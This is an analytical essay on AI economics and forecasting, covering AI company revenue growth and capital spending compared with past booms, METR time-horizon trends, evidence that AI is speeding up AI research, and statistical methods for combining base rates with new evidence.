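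Some details of the accounts are uncertain. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that 5–7% of this year's revenue came from customers the company later found to be breaking its usage policies. But leaving out a constant share of revenue would not change the growth rate, because it would lower every row of the table by the same proportion.

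OpenAI's accounts are private, so its figures come from leaks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports that revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50% from the second. It also notes that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts the run rate at the end of November at about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier. At that rate, the fourth quarter would bring in $12.5 billion, and the last three quarters of 2026 about $29 billion. The projection made in 2025 for all of 2026 was $30 billion. If the first quarter brought in $5–6 billion, revenue for the year would be near $35 billion, about 2.7 times what OpenAI expected for 2025 and probably a narrow record.

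EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nevertheless nearly 20% below internal projections, which must have risen considerably since 2025. Its revenue has also fallen behind its earlier trend. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) measured growth of 3.2 times a year up to August 2025, when the run rate was $13 billion. Extending that trend gives $61 billion for November 2026, about a fifth more than the reported figure.

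Anthropic's growth has slowed too, from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the company returned to an operating loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the third quarter "not good growth" but expects a recovery in the fourth. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year, faster than any large company in Epoch AI's search. The closest cases offer mixed evidence about what comes next. Apart from Nvidia, Epoch AI found only Gilead and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy more than doubling revenue of over $10 billion in one year, and revenue at both levelled off and declined over the following two years. Gilead depended on one new drug and Cheniere on a spike in gas prices, so the comparison is most worrying for an AI company that relies on a single product, such as a coding tool.

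### Capital expenditure on three scales

In dollars, AI investment is easily the largest that private companies have ever made in a technology. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the year. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon's total includes its warehouses. A record in dollars is also weak evidence of anything new, as shown above.

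A share of GDP is more informative. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American spending on AI data centres will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year. Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* compares this with 2.24% for American railways between 1870 and 1890, which exceeded the comparable figures for canals, electrification, interstate highways and the internet. AI would rank first of six, which would happen by chance one time in six. Its share would be 1.6 times that of the railways, and if α were 1, 62% of new records would beat the old one by at least that much.

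The 3.63% is also mostly a forecast, because six of its eight years lie ahead. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate has risen a lot from the roughly 2.8% that Columbia Business School reported earlier. The four companies' plans for 2026 alone come to about 2.3% of American GDP, which is around $32 trillion. Adding Oracle, SpaceX and two smaller cloud companies, CoreWeave and Nebius, raises the total to about $970 billion, or 3%, using figures from *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*, an investor site's comparison. Both percentages overstate American investment in AI, because some of the money goes abroad or to other uses. Epoch AI's method is cleaner because it counts only spending within the United States and, for computers, only the part above the previous trend.

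Britain spent 6.7% of its national income on railways in the peak year. A peak year is higher than an eight-year average, but no single year of AI spending has yet come close to that share. AI investment may therefore be a record for the United States but not for the world.

The third scale allows for how long the assets last. Google says that about 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and the rest on data centres, which last from seven to forty years. If all AI investment has this split, buildings last 25 years and every asset loses value evenly, eight years of spending 3.63% of GDP a year would leave assets worth about 16% of a year's GDP. Eight years of railway building at 2.24% a year, on assets that last 40 years, would leave almost exactly the same amount. AI investment would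 therefore not set a clear record on this scale, because so much of it replaces equipment that has worn out or become obsolete.

Short-lived assets aren't new to investment booms either. Output from a typical shale-oil well falls by more than half in its first year, so producers had to keep drilling just to maintain production.

### From cash to debt

Until recently, the way companies paid for AI was one of the strongest reasons to distinguish it from railways and telecoms. In the first nine months of 2025, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta generated $401.7 billion of cash from their operations and spent $257.4 billion, or 64% of it, on capital investment. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* reports that in the same months of 2026 they generated $498 billion and spent $496.7 billion, or 99.7%.

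Spending was above 100% of operating cash flow at three of the four companies in the third quarter. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in. A year earlier, they had $36.4 billion left over. Microsoft still had a surplus.

Companies are covering the difference with outside money. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, and Meta is trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) argued in *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, that the scale of planned investment would force companies to move from operating cash to debt, with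 private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) playing a rapidly growing part.

Some of the borrowing doesn't appear on the technology companies' balance sheets. Meta, for example, owns only 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease them from 2028 and 2029. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Data Centers*, warns that such arrangements increase leverage and make risks harder to see while protecting the companies' credit ratings.

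Shale producers in the 2010s spent more than their operating cash flow, so AI's present ratio of spending to cash flow is within the historical range. The four companies remain far more profitable than the shale producers or the telecoms start-ups were, and could return to funding themselves by building less. That would help their lenders, but investment would fall.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

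When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, it also raised $26 billion privately from companies that include its suppliers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) lists the companies as AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* lists Amazon but not TSMC. Either way, companies that sell chips or computing power to Anthropic invested money that it can spend on those products.

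The telecoms boom provides a well-known precedent. Lucent, an American maker of telecoms equipment, lent money to the young companies that bought its products. By late 2000 it had committed about $8 billion to customer financing, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. Winstar, one of its largest borrowers, went bankrupt in April 2001, and Lucent lost a customer and much of the money it had lent to Winstar.

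The Anthropic deal is much smaller relative to the suppliers, whose combined annual revenue is over $1 trillion, although it's only one of several such deals. It also involves shares instead of loans. A company can't default on its shares, so the investment can lose value without pushing the customer into bankruptcy. At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and $69.8 billion in purchase and lease commitments due within twelve months, so it wasn't relying on its suppliers to pay its immediate bills.

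OpenAI looks more like Lucent's customers. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom implied spending of about $1.3 trillion within a decade. Supplier finance in AI therefore has a precedent, and its danger depends on the customer.

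### Speed of adoption

The claim that AI has spread five times as fast as electricity, the internet or smartphones depends on the start date chosen for each technology. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 leaves out AI's decades as a research field, so counting the internet from its years as a research network would make its spread look too slow by comparison. Electricity also required wiring in every house, whereas ChatGPT reached people who already had a phone or a computer.

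Other free apps are a closer match, and among them ChatGPT doesn't hold the record. It reached 100 million users in two months, by a widely quoted estimate. Meta's social network Threads had 100 million sign-ups in five days in July 2023, because Instagram users could join with their existing accounts.

Payment is a stricter measure of adoption. About 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that PYMNTS summarises. This implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, more than a billion of whom don't pay. Business adoption has been faster. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the number of customers bringing Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months. Net revenue retention, which compares existing customers' current spending with their spending a year earlier,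 was about 900%. Much of the growth therefore came from customers who already used Claude and now spend far more.

### The results

| Fact | Scale | Past cases | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's revenue, 3.9× in six months | Growth of booked revenue from about $10bn | At most about 2.3× in a year | Record by a wide margin |
| OpenAI's revenue, about 2.7× in 2026 | The same | The same | Probably a narrow record |
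| AI capex, $720–740bn at four companies in 2026 | Dollars | Lower in every earlier boom | Record, but uninformative |
| AI capex, 3.63% a year projected | Share of GDP | US railways 2.24%; British railways 6.7% at their peak | Record for the US only, if the projection holds |
| AI assets after eight years, about 16% | Surviving value as a share of GDP | US railways, about 16% | Within range |
| Capex at 99.7% of operating cash | Share of operating cash flow | Shale, above 100% | Within range |
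| Suppliers' $26bn placement in Anthropic | Share of suppliers' revenue | Lucent, about a quarter | Within range |
| Six-year equipment lives | Years | Shorter for shale wells, longer for railways | Within range |
| Consumer use of AI | Share of the population, or time to 100 million users | A fifth as fast for the internet; faster for Threads | Depends on the comparison |
| AI models writing over 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase | Share of a developer's own work | None recorded | No comparable measure |

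Anthropic's revenue growth is the clearest measured record here. AI's role in its own development is the clearest case that lacks a comparable measure. Most financing facts have precedents.

### What novelty permits

A new feature weakens an analogy only if it affects what caused the earlier outcomes. One way to check is to imagine the old case with the new feature added and ask whether the outcome would have changed. The American telecoms bust, which came from overestimating demand, is a good case to try.

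Widespread adoption fails this check, because about half of American adults already used the internet in 2000 and that didn't save the companies that had laid the cable. Higher spending fails too, since telecoms companies that had spent twice as much on the same assumptions would only have had larger debts. Short-lived equipment would have made a difference, but only after the crash. If fibre had worn out in six years, the surplus would have gone by 2007 and building would have resumed sooner, but shareholders and lenders would still have lost their money.

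Revenue growth passes this test, at least in principle. Telecoms companies whose revenue had grown as fast as Anthropic's could have paid their debts. But AI revenue has to grow faster than the companies assumed when they signed their contracts, and past growth doesn't settle whether it will. OpenAI grew at a historic pace and still fell 20% short of its own plans. According to The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026), Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion of its $895.4 billion in commitments before the end of 2030. That is $105 billion a year over the four and a quarter years from October 2026. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year. Its revenue has to grow by more than half to cover these commitments out of sales, before it pays its staff or anything else.

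## Extending capability trends and estimating their error

AI's own record can supply precedents for forecasting its progress, even though no earlier technology helped to write its own successor and no past boom shows how long AI models' abilities can keep growing at their present rate. If a measure of capability has risen fairly steadily for several years, a forecaster can treat its past changes as precedents for the next one and use the differences between them to estimate the forecast's likely error. This assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue, so the forecaster also has to judge the chance that the trend will break.

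### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built a forecasting method from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They take the logarithm of a technology's cost, which turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line. They assume that the logarithm changes each year by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. To forecast the cost τ years ahead, they start from the latest value and add τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. If the shocks are independent and have standard deviation K, the variance of the forecast error is

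K²(τ + τ²/m).

The K²τ part comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The K²τ²/m part comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows the further the forecast extends. The two parts are equal when the forecast covers as long a period as the record. If the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes, the variance rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which doubles it for m = 5 but adds only 12% for m = 20.

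This model is a random walk with drift, so shocks are permanent. A forecaster who fits a straight line through all the points treats shocks as temporary and expects the cost to return to the line after an unusually good year. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, solar panels and DNA sequencing. For each date in the record, they fitted it to the five most recent yearly changes and forecast the years that followed, producing 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the theory predicts, once they allowed for good years tending to follow good years. That allowance matters most for unlikely outcomes. The cost of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond gave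 a probability of about 5% that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price. If they had treated each year's shock as independent, the probability would have been only about 1%.

The test probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. Someone looking at a promising technology in its early years can't know whether it will turn out like the ones they dropped.

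Measuring progress against something other than time doesn't help much. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. The two usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Similarly, a forecaster who extends AI progress against both time and computing power shouldn't treat agreement between the two results as independent confirmation.

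### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind in AI is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A five-hour horizon therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

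In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks. The horizon's doubling time depended heavily on which models were included in the fit.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 | Growth over two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 414 minutes | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 471 minutes | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 566 minutes | 300-fold |

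The forecasts in the third column start from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and which had a horizon of 320 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed 73 days later. With a doubling time of d days, the forecast is 320 × 2^(73/d) minutes. METR measured 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, well above all three forecasts.

The comparison isn't exact, because METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, is included in the 719 but not in the 320. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file in October gave Opus 4.5 about 4.9 hours, or 294 minutes. Starting from 294 minutes lowers the forecasts to about 380, 430 and 520 minutes, which makes the error larger.

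Even so, the gap is weak evidence that progress sped up. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 in January ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so measurement error could explain much of the gap. Some of it is probably noise that won't carry over to the next model, so the next forecast shouldn't simply start from 719, as a pure random walk would.

The choice of doubling time changes the forecast by about a third over 73 days and by a factor of 23 over two years. A shorter record follows recent changes more closely, but it also increases the variance. Halving the record length m doubles the τ²/m term, which is the part of the variance that comes from the drift.

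### What the doubling time leaves out

METR's doubling times are more reliable than its time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times from sources such as failed attempts and tasks that only one or two people had tried. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but if every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

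Doubling the time a task takes humans may also not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for the models barely rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain part of the fast growth since 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, so later models needed relatively little improvement to reach 30 minutes. Models with horizons of several hours are already past that range, which is a reason to prefer the 131-day doubling time to the 89-day one.

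### Putting an error on the forecast

The error formula needs a value for K, and METR's series is too short to estimate it well. Farmer and Lafond's data allow a rough estimate, because the technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically. DNA sequencing improved fastest, by 0.84 a year in natural logarithms, and had a K of 0.83. A doubling time of 131 days amounts to 1.93 a year, more than twice as fast. Extending the straight line they fitted to 1.93 gives K = 1.5, while extending their fitted curve gives 0.8. Neither estimate is very reliable, because they measured costs and METR measures task lengths, but METR described its early trend as smooth, which favours the lower one.

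With K = 0.8 and six years of data, the standard error is a factor of 2.4 after one year, 3.7 after two and 5.5 after three. The two-year forecast of 48-fold growth therefore has a range of 13-fold to 177-fold, which should contain the true value about two-thirds of the time. This range is wide, but a factor of 3.7 is less than two doublings, or about eight months of growth at the forecast rate, so the forecast is much more useful for estimating when models will reach a given level than for estimating what level they will have reached on a given date.

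### The Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. It estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model, which allows it to compare models that took different tests. The series can continue when old tests that every model passes drop out of use, as long as harder ones replace them. The disadvantage is that a point on the index has no meaning outside it.

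Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These rates imply doubling times of about 130 and 111 days. The first is close to METR's 131 days, which is reassuring, although the rule of thumb came from models that METR had measured.

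### How often trends break

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 37 past technological trends and found ten large ones, each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The first nuclear weapons, for example, abruptly raised the energy that an explosive of a given weight could release. If the records averaged a century in length, each trend had about a 0.3% chance of a large jump in a given year. That estimate is probably too high, since the researchers chose many of the trends because they suspected a jump.

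A change of speed is more relevant to AI than a single jump, and it's harder to count. Farmer and Lafond studied several technologies that clearly changed speed, but they found such breaks neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless. Their forecast errors already include the effects of those breaks, so a forecaster who takes K from their data and then adds an allowance for ordinary breaks would count the same risk twice. A further allowance is justified only for something that their technologies lacked.

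### Ceilings and shortages

Some apparent slowdowns in AI progress are artifacts of measurement. Of METR's 228 tasks, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. METR said in January that the newest models could do most of the 228 tasks. Once a model passes nearly every task, the fitted curve depends on a handful of them, so the estimated time horizon is mostly guesswork.

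Scores in percent need a different scale, because a straight line eventually passes 100%. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 40% to 60% in a year. Extending a straight line through the scores gives 80% the next year and 100% the year after. Extending a straight line through their log-odds gives 77% and 88%, and the forecast always stays below 100%.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on a harder set of METR tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful. A forecaster who extends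 the time horizon trend is therefore forecasting performance on tasks that a computer can mark, and needs separate evidence about other tasks.

Shortages could slow progress. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that electricity and chip supplies would allow a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030, with electricity the tightest limit. Computing power per run could then keep growing roughly fourfold a year until 2030, if companies kept paying for it. METR saw no sign of a serious shortage of computing power, data or ideas at Anthropic over the next twelve months. METR was not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

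### AI that does AI research

The technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data did little to speed up their own development, but AI might steepen its own capability trend if each better model helps researchers produce the next one sooner.

The strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic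 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with a doubling. Writing code faster doesn't speed up some parts of AI research, such as waiting for an experiment to run. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time.

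There are several reasons to discount the doubling:

- **The baseline.** METR acknowledges that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was then catching up with its competitors, which is easier than leading.
- **Other inputs.** Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that computing power for training did not grow faster than before, but companies also pay for experiments, data and staff.
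- **The measure.** The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in everything else.
- **Secrecy.** Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

The withheld information doesn't necessarily support the sceptics. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put its central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). After the November report, Anthropic's co-founder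 Sam McCandlish agreed with many of its conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

The acceleration is also much less visible from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz believes the acceleration is real and dangerous, but grants that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The case for a lasting change depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released.

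OpenAI's figures show heavy use of AI but no doubling. Its agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) used to work an average of 0.5 eight-hour days per researcher each day, and that has risen 11-fold to 5.7. Yet the company's version of the index has grown only 17% faster than Epoch AI's. The two rates cover different periods, and research done this autumn will mostly affect later models, so a larger effect may still appear. OpenAI's researchers say the key ideas behind its latest models came mainly from people.

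OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also gives the agents' estimated success rates on real research work.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a METR-style curve to these figures gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubles every five months, close to METR's trend, but from a far lower level than METR's tests suggest. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, although two data points are a poor guide to tasks that short. Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google. He concludes that forecasts based on tests greatly exaggerate both what AI can do in real research and how fast it is improving.

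Naam is right about the level. METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and specialists working on their own projects can be up to ten times as fast, but that cannot fully explain Naam's gaps, which are more than 30-fold. His claim about speed holds for reliable work but not for work that succeeds half the time. OpenAI also warns that researchers may give agents different tasks as the models improve. If those tasks are harder, the success rates understate the progress.

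A doubled pace is plausible at Anthropic but unproven for the field as a whole. A forecast should include it as a second trend beside the historical one, because widening the error range equally in both directions would also make a slowdown look more likely. If all the leading companies doubled their pace, the Capabilities Index would rise by about 28 points a year instead of 14. After one year, the extra 14 points would mean models could do tasks about seven times as long as the historical trend predicts, whereas the ordinary error over a year is a factor of 2.4. A year of data from released models should therefore be enough to tell the two trends apart.

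## Combining base rates with new features in one probability

A forecaster who has counted past cases, tested what is new about AI and extended the trends may still have conflicting numbers. For example, half of comparable booms might have ended in a crash, while AI companies' revenue growth suggests this boom is safer. Different methods of combining such evidence into one probability can give 20%, 33% or 38% from the same 50% base rate and similar opinions about AI, so the choice of method and the reason for it matter.

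### Moving an estimate towards the average

Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when books of that kind sell 4,000 on average. Sales are hard to predict, so the best forecast lies between the two numbers:

corrected forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average).

Here r is the correlation between forecasts of this kind and the outcomes. It is 1 if the forecasts are perfect and 0 if they are worthless. A publisher without good records can estimate r by asking what fraction of the time they could pick the better seller of two manuscripts. If that fraction is q, r is roughly 2q − 1. Being right 80% of the time gives r = 0.6 and a corrected forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

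Forecasters can also apply the formula loosely to probabilities. If half of past booms crashed and the details of AI suggest a 10% chance of a crash, an r of 0.6 gives 26% and an r of 0.3 gives 38%. Nobody has a long record of forecasts about technology booms to calculate r from, and people tend to set it too high. Kahneman and Tversky warn that outcomes look more predictable in hindsight, and that people remember the times when a strong first impression turned out to be right.

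Even information that helps predict a case narrows the range of likely outcomes less than people expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for one case is √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for its class, where r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. The range is 80% as wide when r is 0.6 and 92% as wide when r is 0.4.

The correction is only appropriate if the original estimate ignored the class average. To check this, the publisher can estimate what share of manuscripts would have impressed them more and what share of books sell more than 12,000 copies. If both are 5%, the publisher matched the sales estimate to the impression and ignored the average. Many people who forecast AI already have the dot-com crash in mind, so applying the full correction to their estimates would count the base rate twice.

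The method's main failure is that it hardly ever predicts an outcome beyond the range of past cases. Anthropic's annual revenue grew 3.9-fold in the six months to September 2026. If comparable companies grow by 10% in half a year, a forecaster who had correctly predicted the 3.9-fold growth and then applied the method with an r of 0.6 would have lowered the forecast to 2.8-fold. Kahneman and Tversky accept this limitation because a forecaster who tries to catch the few exceptional cases will wrongly label many others as exceptional. This trade-off suits a publisher with hundreds of books better than a forecaster with a single case, for whom the exceptional outcome may be the one that matters. Kahneman and Tversky also noted that nobody had systematically tested their procedure.

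### Multiplying the odds

Another method starts with the odds from the base rate and multiplies them by a Bayes factor for each new feature:

new odds = base-rate odds × B₁ × B₂ × …

Suppose AI has two features, each half as common in booms that crashed as in booms that did not. Each has a Bayes factor of 1/2, so odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 4, and the probability of a crash falls from 50% to 20%. This is correct only if the features are independent, both among the booms that crashed and among those that didn't. If they are one feature described twice, the forecaster should count it once, and the probability falls only to 33%.

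Most pairs of features are somewhere in between. Suppose there were 20 past booms, half of which crashed. The builders were highly profitable in 4 of the crashed booms and 8 of the others, and they paid for construction out of their own cash in 4 of the crashed booms and 8 of the others. Each feature alone multiplies the odds of a crash by 1/2. But 3 of the crashed booms and 7 of the others had both features, so the two together multiply the odds by 3/7, not by the 1/4 that would apply if they were independent. The first feature lowers the probability of a crash from 50% to 33%, and adding the second lowers it only to 30%.

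AI's apparent advantages overlap in the same way. High profits, construction paid for from cash, proven demand and long order books all partly reflect how much customers already pay these companies. They aren't identical, since the largest spenders were still very profitable in 2026 when construction used nearly all their operating cash. But a forecaster who adjusts the odds fully for each advantage, as if it were independent of the others, will become far too confident. Ten features that each multiply the odds by a modest 0.8 would cut a 50% probability to below 10%.

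People are poor at noticing this kind of repetition. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' class standing from their first-year grades. They predicted about the same standing from a single B as from an A and a C, but were much more confident when they had only the B. Their confidence depended more on whether the evidence was consistent than on how much of it they had. A list of AI's strengths can be persuasive for the same reason, even if every item comes from the same revenue figures.

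The base rate may also already reflect a feature. If a forecaster gave software industries more weight in the base rate because AI companies are profitable, applying a Bayes factor for those profits would count them twice. It helps to write down where each feature enters the forecast, group the features that share a cause, and give each group one Bayes factor.

The method fails when nobody can estimate the factors. A few dozen booms provide little evidence of how often two features occur together, and for a truly new feature there is no record. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out that Bayesian methods still let people express their beliefs where no reference class exists, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. But the factor is then an opinion, and multiplying it correctly doesn't add evidence for it.

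### Averaging over whether the analogy holds

A forecaster may doubt the comparison with past booms altogether. In that case they can calculate a mixture:

P(crash) = w × P(crash if the analogy holds) + (1 − w) × P(crash if it fails),

where w is the probability that the analogy holds. With w = 0.6, a 50% chance of a crash if it holds and a 20% chance if it fails, the answer is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%.

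The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg applied the same idea to scientific risks, including the possible dangers of particle-physics experiments. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), they point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster assuming its main argument is correct. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Flawed arguments are not rare. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a finding that one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flawed statistical results.

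The possibility of error therefore matters most when a forecast is extreme. If a trend model gives a 1% chance that AI capability will stall next year, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong and a 30% chance of a stall in that case, the overall probability of a stall is 3.9%. Kahneman and Tversky observe that experts often assume normal conditions and say that otherwise "all bets are off". To use a mixture, experts must also estimate how likely abnormal conditions are and how likely the outcome is under them.

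Unlike Bayes factors, a mixture also limits how far novelty can move the forecast. With a weight of w = 0.6 on the analogy and a 50% base rate, the probability of a crash can't fall below 30%, even when a failed analogy would mean no risk of a crash.

The probability of a crash if the railway analogy fails is the weakest estimate because it has the least evidence behind it. If it could be anything from 5% to 60%, the combined estimate of 38% becomes a range from 32% to 54%. Even if AI is not like the railways, AI shares could crash for a new reason, such as a cheap model that makes much of the planned computing power unnecessary. It is a common mistake to assume that they won't crash just because the analogy fails.

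### Events that have never happened

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) defines AGI as an AI system that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as any human and at no greater cost. No reference class contains such a system. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard only how much effort had since gone into the field and that it hadn't yet produced AGI.

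The traditional tool for this problem is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance of success after n failures and no successes as 1/(n + 2). Applied to AI, it implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. The answer also depends on the unit of time. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance within ten years rises to 99%. Davidson therefore replaces the 2 with a number that reflects how hard the project looked at the start. In its simplest form,

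chance at the next trial = 1/(n + 1/p),

where p is the probability of success at the first trial. The chance of success within the next k trials is k/(n + 1/p + k − 1).

His central value for p is 1/300 a year. The 64 years of failure up to the end of 2020 lower the annual chance to 1/364, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Laplace's rule would give 20%. Those failures reduce the annual chance by less than a fifth, so anyone who thinks AGI by 2036 is extremely unlikely needs a better reason than the field's record of failure.

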